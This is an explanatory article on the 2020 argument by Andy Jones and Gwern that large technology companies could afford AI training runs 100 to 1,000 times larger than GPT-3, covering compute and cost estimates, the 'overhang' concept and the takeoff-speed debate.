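# The 2020 argument that technology giants were drastically underspending on AI scaling

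## What was claimed in 2020, and by whom

In the summer of 2020, several writers argued that the largest technology companies could afford to train artificial intelligence (AI) models 100 to 1,000 times larger than any that then existed, and could start immediately, but were failing to do so. They were responding to GPT-3, a text-generating program that the San Francisco company OpenAI had announced in May. Outside estimates put the computing cost of training it at about $5 million. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent several thousand times that amount a year on research and equipment.

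Andy Jones and Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer usually known as Gwern, made the argument in two texts in 2020. Jones's *Are we in an AI overhang?* was a short post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss reasoning and the risks of AI. Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* was a long essay, written over several months on a personal website. Jones and Gwern gave much the same reasons for thinking that far larger models were affordable, but they expected different things to follow.

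### GPT-3 and how to measure it

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, a very long list of adjustable numbers that start out random. During training, the program predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a passage, compares the prediction with the real text, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the prediction better. It repeats this over billions of tokens. The whole computation is called a training run. It happens once, and each use of the finished model takes little computation by comparison.

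Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. That was ten times more than any earlier "dense" model, meaning one that uses every parameter in every prediction. The first GPT, two years before, had roughly 100 million. OpenAI had barely changed the design since GPT-2 in 2019. It had mostly added parameters and text, and trained the model for longer. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, mostly from a filtered copy of the web, using Nvidia V100 graphics processors in a cluster that Microsoft provided.

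GPT-3 impressed people because it could pick up a task from a few examples typed into its prompt, with no further training. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, it scored 86.4 per cent this way, about 18 points above the previous best. It could unscramble words and do three-digit arithmetic, and it wrote short news articles that human judges had trouble telling from real ones. Brown and colleagues reported that it still struggled on other tests, including some of reading comprehension and some of whether one sentence follows from another.

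Researchers measure a training run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it performs. A model like GPT-3 needs about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. For GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, that comes to about 3.15 × 10²³ operations, close to the usual figure of 3.14 × 10²³. A more convenient unit is the petaflop/s-day, the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. GPT-3 took about 3,640 of these. Gwern pointed out that this was only twice OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that Google's sister company DeepMind had built in 2017, three years before GPT-3.

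A 100-fold run, meaning one with 100 times GPT-3's training compute, would take about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and a 1,000-fold run would take about 3 × 10²⁶. People writing in 2020 were often imprecise about what they were multiplying, and some counted parameters. Jones was counting compute, as the post's estimate of training text shows. Jones assumed that the amount of text grows with the square root of compute, and so estimated that a model 1,000 times larger would need 10 trillion tokens, about 33 times what GPT-3 was trained on. A model with 100 times the parameters needs 100 times the compute if the text stays the same, and more if the text grows too. But a model can have a huge parameter count and a modest training run if only a fraction of its parameters are active at a time.

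The cost estimate in circulation came from Lambda, a company that rents out computing. Li, in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, calculated that training GPT-3 would take 355 years on a single chip and cost $4.6 million at the lowest cloud price on the market. Lambda's *GPT-3 A Hitchhiker's Guide* dates the estimate to 3 June 2020, within days of GPT-3's announcement. The estimate is a final-run cost, which covers only the computing for one successful run. The development cost also includes earlier experiments, failed runs and salaries. Even the final-run cost was a real burden for OpenAI. Brown and colleagues disclosed that a bug had left some test questions in the training text, and that they had not retrained the model because of what a second run would cost. Jones argued that a company the size of Google would hardly have noticed the expense.

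### Jones: an overhang, and a ramp within months

An overhang is a gap between what existing money and hardware could build and what anyone has built. Such a gap can close suddenly once somebody decides to close it. Jones took the term from another LessWrong post, by a writer called orthonormal, and defined an AI overhang as having had the ability to build a transformative system for some time without anyone realising. Jones then wrote, "I am worried we're in an overhang right now."

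Jones's post was published on 27 July 2020, according to its listing on GreaterWrong (2020), a site that mirrors LessWrong. Jones estimated that GPT-3 had cost perhaps $5 million in computing and another $10 million in labour, guessing the labour figure from the length of the author list and the size of OpenAI. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital expenditure, meaning long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. "Very roughly", Jones wrote, that came to $100 billion a year. Jones called GPT-3's costs "insignificant" by comparison, and considered spending a billion dollars or more on a model 100 times larger "entirely plausible right now". Jones also cited Waymo, Google's self-driving-car offshoot, which was raising $2 billion at a time for a technology much further from the market.

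Jones therefore predicted that GPT-3 would trigger 100-fold projects at Google, Facebook and similar companies, "with timelines measured in months". The phrase is vague, and Jones later regretted not having been more concrete, but a later comment by Jones under the same post puts its upper limit at 18 months, which would be January 2022. Jones thought executives only had to stop regarding language research as a charming sideline and start asking when it would turn a profit.

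In the post, Jones estimated the size of the overhang in money and chips, and stated fairly firmly that companies could build a system orders of magnitude more powerful than GPT-3. Jones was more careful about whether such a system would be transformative, which the definition of an overhang requires, and called it "plausible" that a 1,000-fold successor would be obviously better than people at a wide range of economic activities. If it was, investment would lead to more investment until the largest models took up a substantial share of world output. If it wasn't, progress would slow to the pace of hardware improvements.

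The sums are rough. A billion dollars buys a 100-fold larger run in one paragraph and a 1,000-fold larger run in another, because Jones moved between pessimistic and optimistic prices for computing. The forecast of "months" also fits badly with the post's own list of obstacles. Jones treated the money as immediately available and doubted that most of the seven obstacles would stop a quick scale-up, but allowed that three might take longer than months to overcome: letting the model read longer passages at once, devising and checking methods to make hundreds of thousands of chips work together, and increasing chip production, since several companies scaling up 100-fold could exhaust the supply.

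In the discussion below the post, a reader asked whether there might be a better than 30 per cent chance that Google was right to hold back, at least for the next five years. Jones readily granted "at least 30%", but replied that anyone who believed this should still spend the billion dollars for the remaining 70 per cent chance of being first with a technology worth a trillion. On those figures the argument holds even if success is very unlikely, because a one per cent chance of a trillion dollars is worth ten billion on average, ten times the stake. It depends instead on the size of the prize and on whether the company that pays for the first such model would get to keep that prize, a question Jones had raised under the heading of commoditisation and set aside.

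### Gwern: just as cheap, and few takers

Gwern's essay covers much more than Jones's post. Its main subject is the scaling hypothesis, the view that simple neural networks become generally intelligent if they are large enough and train on enough varied data. Gwern considered GPT-3 the best evidence so far that the hypothesis might be true. The essay raises the point about money in reply to people who thought the approach was too expensive to continue.

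Gwern agreed that GPT-3 was extravagant by the standards of academic machine learning, but argued that it was cheap compared with scientific, commercial, military or government budgets. He mocked researchers for balking at runs that cost more than a ten-thousandth of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb, when going 100 times further would cost at most a hundredth of it. Models with trillions of parameters needed only thousands of chips and perhaps $10 million to $100 million, by Gwern's estimate. Gwern called such sums "trivial in terms of Big Science", meaning large publicly funded research, and compared with what the Google group had already spent on Waymo and on AlphaGo and AlphaStar, DeepMind's programs for playing Go and the computer game StarCraft II.

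So far, Gwern's argument is the same as Jones's, except that the price is somewhat lower. Gwern also expected models to keep growing, but thought a tenfold increase was too timid and wrote of models 100 to 1,000 times larger, "trained on a fancy new supercomputer". But Gwern took almost the opposite view from Jones on how other organisations would respond. In the essay's opening pages, Gwern calls it "unlikely that many entities will modify their research philosophies", and even less likely that they would start an arms race. Gwern thought OpenAI's rivals lacked conviction, which neither money nor chips could give them.

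The essay is an awkward record of what was predicted in 2020 because Gwern kept revising it. In the newsletter *July 2020 News* (2020), Gwern mentions having "considerably expanded" it that month, and one passage is dated 26 October, by which time Gwern could already see how rivals had behaved over the first five months. But the view was not hindsight, since Gwern had expressed it in nearly the same words in a comment under Jones's post during the first round of discussion.

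That comment answered a reader who had asked why Google and DeepMind had not already trained such a model, since their people were not stupid and Google had invented the transformer, the type of network on which GPT-3 rests. Gwern replied that they did not believe in the scaling hypothesis as OpenAI's leaders did, and would not try to overtake OpenAI "until it's too late". Jones found it hard to believe that this could last. Jones argued that asking why a competitor has a capability that one's own company lacks "is not a hard thought to have, especially among tech executives", and that OpenAI had just made the thought harder to avoid by opening GPT-3 to outside programmers. Another participant compared the situation to that of established carmakers, which had moved slowly on electric cars even though any of them could have seen for 15 years that these were the future. Gwern agreed with the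 comparison.

Jones and Gwern thus agreed that the obstacle was the beliefs of the people who controlled the budgets, but they disagreed about how much it would take to change them. Jones thought one striking demonstration was enough and expected a broad, fast increase in spending. Gwern had watched researchers dismiss a series of OpenAI's demonstrations, starting with the first GPT, and saw no reason why the latest would persuade them. Jones's view implied that several large companies would have 100-fold projects by early 2022, while Gwern's implied that OpenAI would continue largely alone. Gwern suggested watching whether anyone joined in beyond the handful of groups that already trained large models.

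### How widely people shared the idea

A third person also made the budget comparison, in a mid-2020 forum thread where people were trading examples of GPT-3's output. Citing the $4.6 million estimate, this reader remarked that Google, Microsoft, Amazon or the US Department of Defense could easily afford a model two orders of magnitude larger, possibly three. That is the same 100 to 1,000 times, though the reader mentioned it in passing and was mainly describing what GPT-3 could do. The reader had also noticed that OpenAI's own research suggested returns might start to break down at about GPT-3's size, but did not assume that they would.

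Similar expectations also reached people who did not follow AI forums. Marginal Revolution's *gpt 3 etc* (2020), a reader's letter on a popular economics blog, argued only from the pace of growth. The number of parameters had risen about tenfold in 8 months from GPT to GPT-2, and about 100-fold in some 14 months from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and the writer invited readers to extrapolate. This inference is weaker than Jones's, since a trend can stop when the money runs out. Jones and Gwern gave a reason to think that the money was far from running out.

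### How readers received Jones's post

The post has 266 points on LessWrong, several times the score of the posts around it, and 106 comments, according to the listing on GreaterWrong. It also drew considerable attention on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers.

Not everyone on LessWrong accepted the economics. One commenter under Jones's post could not see what Google would use GPT-3 for. The commenter argued that it was probably much more expensive to run than Gmail's sentence-completion program, and that someone able to approve $15 million would have to believe in a large market for it. Gwern answered that a model like GPT-3 could turn web pages and advertisements into compact numerical summaries for Google's existing search and advertising systems, which at Google's scale "ought to be worth billions". This was an assertion, and nobody in the exchange had Google's internal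 figures. Someone also asked for evidence of Jones's claim that GPT-3 had obvious and immediate economic value. The reply cited demonstrations, most of which, as another reader observed, were clever but had no commercial use.

Slashdot, an older technology news site with a more sceptical readership, carried an extract the day after the post appeared. Most of the 85 comments under Slashdot's *Are We in an AI Overhang?* (2020) were unfriendly. One described GPT-3 as a "giant glorified" auto-correct that was good at style but did not understand its subject. Others recalled sixty years of announced breakthroughs, or complained that voice assistants had hardly improved in a decade. A few defended the post, including one who guessed that this might be the equivalent of the first popular web browser, when a technology passes from its developers to its users. Hardly anyone disputed the budget figures,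 and the closest to an objection was a jibe that only an academic would call other people's billions insignificant. The Slashdot critics doubted that a larger GPT-3 would be worth having, and the comparison with corporate budgets does not address that doubt.

Another worry on LessWrong was that the argument might be right and that spreading it might do harm. When one reader offered to share Gwern's comment on other forums, another objected that it was in effect "a persuasive essay for why other groups should compete" with OpenAI, which the objector considered more public-spirited than most laboratories. The objection was to Gwern's account of what rivals lacked, but the same reasoning applies to Jones's post. The worry follows from the argument itself, because if disbelief was the only thing holding the companies back, anyone who argued well for scaling was helping to remove that obstacle.

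After some hesitation, the forum moderator habryka curated the post, which meant sending it to a wider list of readers. When Jones asked why the risk had seemed acceptable, habryka gave several reasons. Open discussion would help people coordinate if there really was an overhang, and Jones had discussed the dangers more than the next person to make the case was likely to. Curation mostly reached readers who already worried about safety, and Hacker News had already spread the post. Habryka also thought the view was already reasonably common among machine learning researchers, so stating it again would change little. This is hard to reconcile with Gwern's description of a profession that disdained the scaling hypothesis. If many researchers already agreed with Jones, a shortage of people with the idea probably wasn't what kept the large companies from spending.

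### The parts of the argument

Jones and Gwern ran together several claims that can be true or false independently. The first is that a 100-fold run, and perhaps a 1,000-fold one, was within the ordinary means of a few companies in 2020. The second is that models would keep improving enough at that size to be worth the price. The third is that the necessary chips, networks and text were available to buy. There was an overhang only if all three were true.

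Both writers said the companies had not spent the money because they did not believe in scaling. That explanation is needed only if the rest of the argument is sound. If returns had been about to run out, or if nobody had known how to make so many chips work as one machine, Google's restraint would have been good judgement. Only Jones forecast a ramp. That forecast could be wrong without undermining the claim of an overhang, and it would be wrong if Gwern was right about the companies.

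## The theoretical argument: why a cheap training run implied an overhang

A low price alone does not show a missed opportunity, because buyers may have no use for what is on sale. Even if a far larger training run was affordable, worth its price and possible with the chips on the market, Jones and Gwern needed two more claims to show an overhang that could close suddenly. First, if neither money nor returns nor hardware kept training runs small, the cause had to be disbelief among the people who controlled the budgets. Second, those people could change their minds overnight, so the largest run could become 100 times larger almost as suddenly.

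Jones and Gwern concluded by elimination that disbelief was holding companies back, so their argument fails if they overlooked another obstacle. A commenter under *Are we in an AI overhang?* suggested that AI still depended on specific breakthroughs, which more parallel research would not necessarily bring any sooner, and that perhaps companies did not scale up "because we can't currently scale". If so, even a convinced executive with a billion dollars could not have scaled up. Gwern thought that competitors could copy OpenAI fairly easily, but added that one should never underestimate the "tweaking and special sauce" this takes. That know-how could be another obstacle, because it takes time to build up and a company can't buy all of it at once.

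### Why belief can jump when chips and income cannot

Three things limit the compute a company uses in its largest training run: the most it can pay for (M), the most it can get enough hardware for (H), and the most its executives think is worth buying (B). The run's training compute is therefore C = min(M, H, B), and how fast C can grow depends on which of the three is smallest.

OpenAI was limited mostly by money. As Gwern explained in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, it had no patron as rich as Google, so it set up a subsidiary that could take investment and hoped that each model would attract the money for the next. Its training runs could grow only as fast as it raised funds. When chip supply is the limit, growth depends on how quickly manufacturers can make more chips, and Jones thought they would struggle to raise output much within months. But when a rich company is held back only by its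 executives' doubts, convincing them lets it scale up immediately to the largest run that its money and chip supply both allow. If it could pay for a 1,000-fold increase but get chips for only a 100-fold one, it would train the 100-fold model and then wait for more chips.

So the overhang, if there was one, was at companies like Google, which had far more money than OpenAI but less conviction. The formula also gives no reason to expect B to rise soon. It only implies that a rise, when it comes, can have a large effect at once.

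### How long a 100-fold increase takes

Jones cited a trend in which the compute used for the largest AI training runs doubled every 3.5 months. At that pace, a 100-fold increase, or about 6.6 doublings, takes 23 months. If spending instead grows 2.4-fold a year and the price of computing stays the same, it takes about 5.3 years. A rich company that decides to make the increase all at once can do it in the time it takes to plan the run, assemble the machines and train the model.

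| How the largest run grows | Time to 100-fold | Time to 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Compute doubles every 3.5 months | 23 months | 35 months |
| Spending grows 2.4-fold a year at constant prices | 5.3 years | 7.9 years |
| A rich company decides to jump | one project cycle | one project cycle, if it can get the chips |

The jump looks much more dramatic when compared with the slower trend than with the faster one, in which compute doubled every 3.5 months. If the project cycle took 18 months, the upper limit that Jones later put on "months", a 100-fold model would arrive only five months ahead of the fast trend but nearly four years ahead of the slow one. Anyone who expected the fast trend to continue therefore already expected something close to Jones's prediction.

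There was good reason to doubt that the doubling would continue. Jones noted that most of it came from rising investment, which would run out. If a run costs $5 million and the cost doubles every 3.5 months, it reaches $1 billion in about 27 months and $1 trillion in a little over five years. Gwern made a similar extrapolation and remarked that most people thought the trend must break down soon, for this sort of reason. The overhang claim was that spending could still grow for two or three more years at the old pace, and that a single company could make that whole increase at once. After that, growth would have to slow to the rate that chips and income allowed.

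### The supercomputers that nobody used for AI

In 1998, the roboticist Hans Moravec tried to forecast when computers would match the brain. Gwern cited his forecast as a case in which the necessary machines existed but AI researchers could not use them. Moravec expected supercomputers to become powerful enough long before AI took off, but he thought their owners would reserve them for more prestigious work, such as physics simulations, and so "AI research must wait for the power to become more affordable". By affordable, he meant a machine costing about $1,000. He expected such machines to reach the level of a lizard or a mouse in the 2010s and to rival a human in the 2020s.

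Gwern thought history had borne this out. People usually date the deep learning boom to AlexNet, an image-recognition network that a graduate student trained in 2012 on two graphics cards with a list price of $500 each. Earlier researchers had tried similar methods and given up too soon. Peter Norvig, who later became a research director at Google, recalled building a neural network with fellow students in about 1981. They let it run overnight and then for another day, and abandoned the approach when it still hadn't worked. Gwern estimated that a 2020 chip could do the same computing in less than a thousandth of a second.

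In 1999 the computer scientist Jim Gray joked that supercomputers ought to be nearing human intelligence "any day now". Since they weren't, he concluded that researchers were missing something fundamental. Gwern's simpler explanation was that nobody was trying, because no owner would let researchers tie up a supercomputer for years while they worked out by trial and error how to train large neural networks.

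The precedent shows that capable hardware can go unused for a long time, but it is weaker evidence for a sudden change. The supercomputers' owners never changed their minds, and even in 2020 Gwern could find hardly any deep learning research outside the natural sciences on Summit, an American government supercomputer. The gap closed because chips became cheap enough for a student to buy without asking anyone. If the same thing happened again, Google would go on ignoring the opportunity until 100-fold runs were cheap enough for OpenAI. That outcome would fit Gwern's low opinion of OpenAI's rivals much better than Jones's forecast of a rush.

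Jones's argument is stronger in one respect, because in 2020 OpenAI had just published a method that could be run on a bigger machine and shown that it worked. No such method was known in 1998, and Gwern accepted that the AI software of the time was never going to lead anywhere.

### After a 1,000-fold run

Jones called this part of the post "straight-up theorycrafting". It starts from a model scaled up 1,000-fold that costs $1 billion to train. If that model is good enough to attract further investment, there is room on paper for another 1,000-fold increase, to $1 trillion a model. Jones doubted that existing markets could invest that much, but thought AI might create companies worth $100 trillion, or governments might fund the work, as the United States had with the Apollo programme. Jones estimated that Apollo took a share of national income equal to about $1 trillion today.

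Jones also considered a more extreme case, in which the 1,000-fold model can design better algorithms and hardware. Those improvements would then speed up further progress, and Jones expected something like AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's scenario, in which the world economy doubles in four years. Jones hoped that progress would instead slow to the pace of hardware improvements, and called that outcome "merely HyperGoogle".

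A calculation in Gwern's essay makes the disappointing outcome look more likely than Jones suggested. In a footnote, Gwern extended the curve of GPT-3's prediction errors to the point where a model would predict text as well as a person. He estimated that this would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's training compute, which is more than two of Jones's 1,000-fold jumps and would cost around $10 trillion at 2020 prices. Gwern himself called the extrapolation irresponsible, and a model one such jump beyond GPT-3 might still be profitable without predicting text as well as a person. But a company could be able to train a much larger model without being able to build one that transforms the economy. Jones's definition of an overhang combined these two abilities, and the budget comparison is evidence only for the first.

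### If it was such a good investment, why had nobody made it?

Economists tend to doubt that a large, obvious profit would go unclaimed. Google employed many of the world's best AI researchers and had more money than it could easily spend. If a billion dollars would buy a good chance at a trillion-dollar technology, someone there should have noticed.

In reply to a similar doubt, Jones argued that a 70 per cent chance of success would justify spending the $1 billion. A training run is worth buying if p × s × V is greater than its cost, where p is the chance that it works, V is the value of the resulting technology, and s is the share of that value that the buyer keeps. If the run costs $1 billion, V is $1 trillion and p is Jones's 70 per cent, the run is worth buying if the company keeps more than about 0.14 per cent of the value.

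This makes the investment look obviously right, but it also makes it more puzzling that well-informed people did not invest. Perhaps they did not believe in scaling, as Jones and Gwern thought, or they may have believed that V was much smaller than a trillion dollars. The reader whose comment prompted Jones's 70 per cent reply had raised the second possibility. Applying enormous computing power to the algorithms of 1997 would have improved their results, the reader pointed out, but the improvement might have been worth nothing to customers. The reader also imagined a self-driving system that cost $20 billion to train, where the company might not earn back its money before competitors caught up.

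That last doubt is about s, the share the buyer keeps, and Jones discussed it under the heading of commoditisation. A drug company can afford expensive research because a patent keeps copies off the market for years. Jones saw no comparable protection for a trained model. If several companies trained similar ones, price competition would leave little profit, and a company that foresaw this would be less likely to spend the billion. Jones doubted that this would matter much while there were still so many "legacy, human-driven systems" to replace.

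The reply does not really answer the objection. Replacing human labour widely makes V large, but with five companies selling nearly the same model, most of that value could go to their customers. Gwern gave a better answer in the comments under the post, where he argued that there may not be five. Several groups trained models larger than GPT-2 after OpenAI announced it, when a hobbyist could do so with free computing from Google. As models get bigger, fewer groups can match them. Gwern compared this with search engines, which get cheaper to build every year, though competing with Google gets no easier. He was unsure whether the outcome would be a monopoly, a small group of sellers or open competition, and thought someone would have to model it properly. A company with a profitable search engine might also pay for a model that brings in no new revenue if it would otherwise lose customers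 to a rival that had one.

The cost of running a large model was also unlikely to be an obstacle. Jones estimated that GPT-3 could produce about 500 pages for a dollar, and that a successor 1,000 times larger would cost $2 a page, which is still very cheap compared with a human writer. The $2 estimate was probably too high. If the training text grows with the square root of compute, as Jones assumed, a training run with 1,000 times the compute produces a model with only about 30 times as many parameters, which would cost closer to six cents a page.

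### Does investment ever jump?

Another criticism comes from the debate over "takeoff", the transition from AI that has a modest effect on the economy to AI that far surpasses people. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argued that this transition would probably be gradual, because a slightly worse version of any system is easier to build. Somebody will therefore build the worse version first, and it will already be having large effects when the better one arrives. The essay defined a takeoff as "slow" if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

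Christiano made the same point about money. If someone can raise a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much to train one that could only transform it, because the profits in those six months would be enormous. In 2020, this meant that if scaling up 100-fold would be hugely profitable, scaling up 10-fold should be profitable too. Someone should do that first and others should respond, so spending should rise quickly but in steps.

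Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned since the early 2000s that advanced AI could destroy humanity, rejected this reasoning in an online conversation about the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He agreed that there is nearly always a slightly worse version, but denied that it has to matter. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, it was almost self-sustaining and produced next to no power. Similarly, he argued, a slightly worse AI may exist without its results persuading a board to "go all in" and put $100 million into scaling. If boards respond to exciting results and ignore merely promising ones, spending can jump even though the technology improves smoothly.

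The two came closest to Jones's argument when they discussed Go. Yudkowsky suggested that computers might have improved so sharply at it because DeepMind had suddenly spent so much more on the game than anyone before. He took Christiano's view to be that this could not happen with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do nearly everything people can, because by then everyone would already be spending all they could afford. Christiano largely accepted this description. He said that things are easier to improve when people have spent little on them, and predicted that AI would attract so much money that the supply of skilled workers would become the main limit.

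Christiano made an exception for the case where people decline to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to the AI's capabilities, "and then one day they become willing". He thought a sudden takeoff very likely in that case. The 2020 argument has the same structure, but with a change in belief instead of willingness.

Christiano's case for gradual change is a weaker objection to Jones than it first seems, because it describes a field that is full of money and attention, and Jones was claiming that language models were not yet such a field in 2020. Both could be right. There might be an overhang early on that disappears once investors notice it, leaving little unspent money to cause a jump later. But they conflict over how models would grow. Christiano's reasoning implies a series of profitable intermediate models, each paying for the next, rather than a leap from GPT-3 to a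 model 100 times larger.

Later work on takeoff built that cycle into a model. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* describe how better AI automates more tasks, which has more economic impact and attracts more investment, which pays for better AI. Although spending in this cycle follows results, the cycle can still move fast. The researcher Tom Davidson, whose version of the model is reviewed in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, expected it to take about three years to get from AI that could do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. The review compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep.

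### Disputes over the word "overhang"

By 2023 people were using "overhang" in so many ways that Zach Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Taboo "compute overhang"*, asked them to stop using it, or at least to define it each time. When Stein-Perlman asked friends what it meant, the most common answer was that the world already has enough hardware for human-level AI. Stein-Perlman considered this definition useless because good enough methods might need very little hardware, so it could be true even if no one was close to building human-level AI. Stein-Perlman preferred to say that there is an overhang to the extent that the largest training runs could quickly be scaled up. This definition fits most of what Jones argued, and it leaves out the requirement that the result be transformative, for which Jones had the least evidence.

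"Overhang" also has an older sense. Anyone who has trained a powerful model already owns enough chips to run many copies of it, because running a model takes far less computing than training it. According to a comment on the blog of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, this usage has become less common. Gwern used both senses. In addition to the unspent budgets, he saw a danger in a "neural net overhang", in which a network costs millions of times more to create than to run. The two senses are easy to confuse, but the older kind of overhang would exist with any large model, even if companies had scaled up to it gradually.

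The term had meanwhile entered the debate over whether governments or companies should pause AI development. Some opponents said a pause would create an overhang. Chips and algorithms would keep improving while the largest training runs stayed the same size, and a dangerous leap would follow when the pause ended. RobertM (2024), a LessWrong developer, replied in *Against "argument from overhang risk"* that the leap would be smaller and slower than they assumed. Progress depends on hardware, algorithms and supporting infrastructure, and a pause would reduce demand for all three. Manufacturers would invest less, fewer people would enter the field, and much of the work not done during the pause would have to be done in sequence afterwards. He took the 2023 chip shortage as evidence that hardware would limit any sudden rebound.

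One commenter estimated that the first training run after a three-year pause could be effectively about 32,000 times larger if, during the pause, chips improved 64-fold, algorithms improved by the same factor, and companies' willingness to spend doubled every year. RobertM replied that the commenter was assuming chipmakers would keep investing at full speed after losing their biggest customers. The commenter answered that Nvidia also sold graphics cards for video games, and that people would still want chips to run existing models.

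RobertM's reasoning, although it was about something else, is also a problem for the 2020 argument. Disbelief affects suppliers in much the same way as a ban. If no company plans a 100-fold run, nobody orders the chips for one, and engineers have no reason to write software that can coordinate so many machines. Companies may have the money, but much of what it is supposed to buy does not exist yet.

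Jones's argument was mainly about an overhang of money, which is different from an overhang of installed chips. Even a company willing to spend the money would have had to wait for chips. Jones estimated that GPT-3 took about 500 chip-years, or 500 chips running for a year. That was around one per cent of the chips Nvidia sold to data centres in a quarter. A run 100 times larger on the same chips would therefore have needed about a full quarter's sales, and one 1,000 times larger would have needed two and a half years' worth.

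Gwern's argument was at least partly about hardware that already existed. He wondered whether a successor to GPT-3 might be "brewing away" in the clusters of specialised AI chips that Google had built for itself, and wrote that Google's researchers "have the hardware, they have the budgets, they have the people". An organisation can close that kind of overhang as quickly as it can reassign machines from other projects, though those projects then lose the machines.

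## Cost estimates: what GPT-3 cost and what a run 100 times larger would have cost

OpenAI published how much computing GPT-3 took, but not what it paid. The $5 million figure that Jones relied on was an outsider's estimate, and other estimates made since 2020 differ from it by as much as a factor of ten. Nearly all of them come from the same simple formula:

cost = (training compute ÷ speed of one chip) × price of an hour on that chip × k

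The estimators agree that training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ operations. They disagree about how fast the chips ran in practice, what an hour on one cost, and k, a multiplier that accounts for costs other than the successful run. The multiplier is 1 for the final-run cost and larger for the development cost.

### How fast the chips ran

Li calculated Lambda's $4.6 million estimate using a theoretical speed for the V100 of 28 teraflop/s, or 28 trillion operations a second. At that speed, a single chip would need 355 years to train GPT-3, and Lambda rented V100s for $1.50 an hour. Nvidia rated the chip at 14 teraflop/s for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and Li doubled this because neural networks can be trained with shorter, 16-bit numbers. The V100 also has tensor cores, circuits for multiplying matrices, which raise its rated speed to 112 teraflop/s or more. Li left them out because they sped up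 real programs much less than the rated speeds suggested.

*Carbontracker* (2020), a paper on the carbon emissions of training, used the full rated speed of the fastest V100, 130 teraflop/s. At that speed, 310 chips could train GPT-3 in 90 days, or only 77 chip-years. This would have cost about $1 million at Lambda's price.

*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) published OpenAI's own measurements of the run. OpenAI used 10,000 V100s for 14.8 days, and each averaged 24.6 teraflop/s, a utilisation of 20 per cent of the chip's theoretical peak of 125. The run took 405 chip-years, which would have cost $5.3 million at Lambda's rate. Li's estimate was therefore good, though partly by luck, because the chip's theoretical speed without its tensor cores happened to be close to its real speed with them.

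Electricity hardly matters to the total. Patterson and colleagues put GPT-3's consumption at 1,287 megawatt-hours, which costs about $130,000 at ten cents a kilowatt-hour.

### What an hour on a chip cost

Lambda's $1.50 was a price for customers who committed for three years. In 2022, the researcher Ben Cottier used higher prices and estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, with a 90 per cent interval of $5 million to $33 million. He assumed 21 per cent utilisation, almost exactly what OpenAI had measured, so nearly all of the difference from Lambda's figure comes from the price. His estimate works out at about $3.60 per chip-hour.

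Either price could be right, because cloud companies charge customers very different amounts. Cottier noted that a one-year commitment took 37 per cent off Google's list price, and assumed that a company using its own chips paid only 30 per cent of the list price. Nobody outside the two companies knows what Microsoft charged OpenAI.

A company that owns its chips pays no rent, so its cost is better measured by the share of the chips' working life that the run uses. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), also by Cottier, spreads the purchase price over two years of use and treats rental prices as an upper bound, since they include the cloud company's profit. A V100 cost $11,458 in 2018. At that price, 405 chip-years cost $2.3 million, not counting servers and networking.

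Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, refined this approach by estimating how much value the hardware lost while OpenAI was using it, at a depreciation rate of about 28 per cent a year, and by including servers and network equipment. They estimated that all the hardware use in GPT-3's development, including experiments, cost $4 million. Two years earlier, Cottier had estimated $49 million for all the compute used in development. The new estimate is twelve times lower mostly because it prices owned hardware instead of rented hardware, and partly because it allows less for experiments.

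The lower figure may be an underestimate. Cottier and colleagues tested their methods on OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to reproduce GPT-3, for which Meta's engineers had logged an actual cost of $1.98 million (793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour). The depreciation method gave $700,000 and rental prices gave $1.5 million. The researchers considered their depreciation estimates accurate only to within a factor of three or four.

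### Experiments, failed runs and staff

In the comments on *Are we in an AI overhang?*, one reader objected that the true cost had to be higher than Jones said, because researchers try many settings and never train a model just once. Another replied that OpenAI's decision not to retrain after the test-question bug suggested it had done only one full-size run.

Both were partly right. Developers usually look for good settings on small models, where mistakes waste little computing, and then apply them to the large one. Patterson and colleagues thought that nobody could afford to repeat a month-long run many times, and cited a project in which the search for a good design had taken about as much computing as the final training. For GPT-3, the smaller versions that OpenAI published alongside it add at least 14 per cent to the computing, not counting failures and anything unpublished.

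Analysts have therefore had to guess k from other projects. *The Cost of Training NLP Models* (2020), written just before GPT-3 appeared, estimated that a single run of T5, an 11-billion-parameter Google model, cost well over $1.3 million at list price, and allowed for two or three such runs. Cottier's 2022 reconstruction used a range of two to five for k, which raised the estimate from $12 million for a single run to $49 million for all computing, with a 90 per cent interval of $15 million to $130 million. Cottier and colleagues later lowered the range for k to 1.2 to 4, with a median of 2.2.

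A company's total research bill can be larger still. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs of released models took about 10 per cent of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. The shares at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 23 and 12 per cent. Those figures suggest a k of between four and ten, but they are a better guide to the cost of running an AI laboratory than to the cost of one model, because they cover all of a company's research, including work for later models and models it never released.

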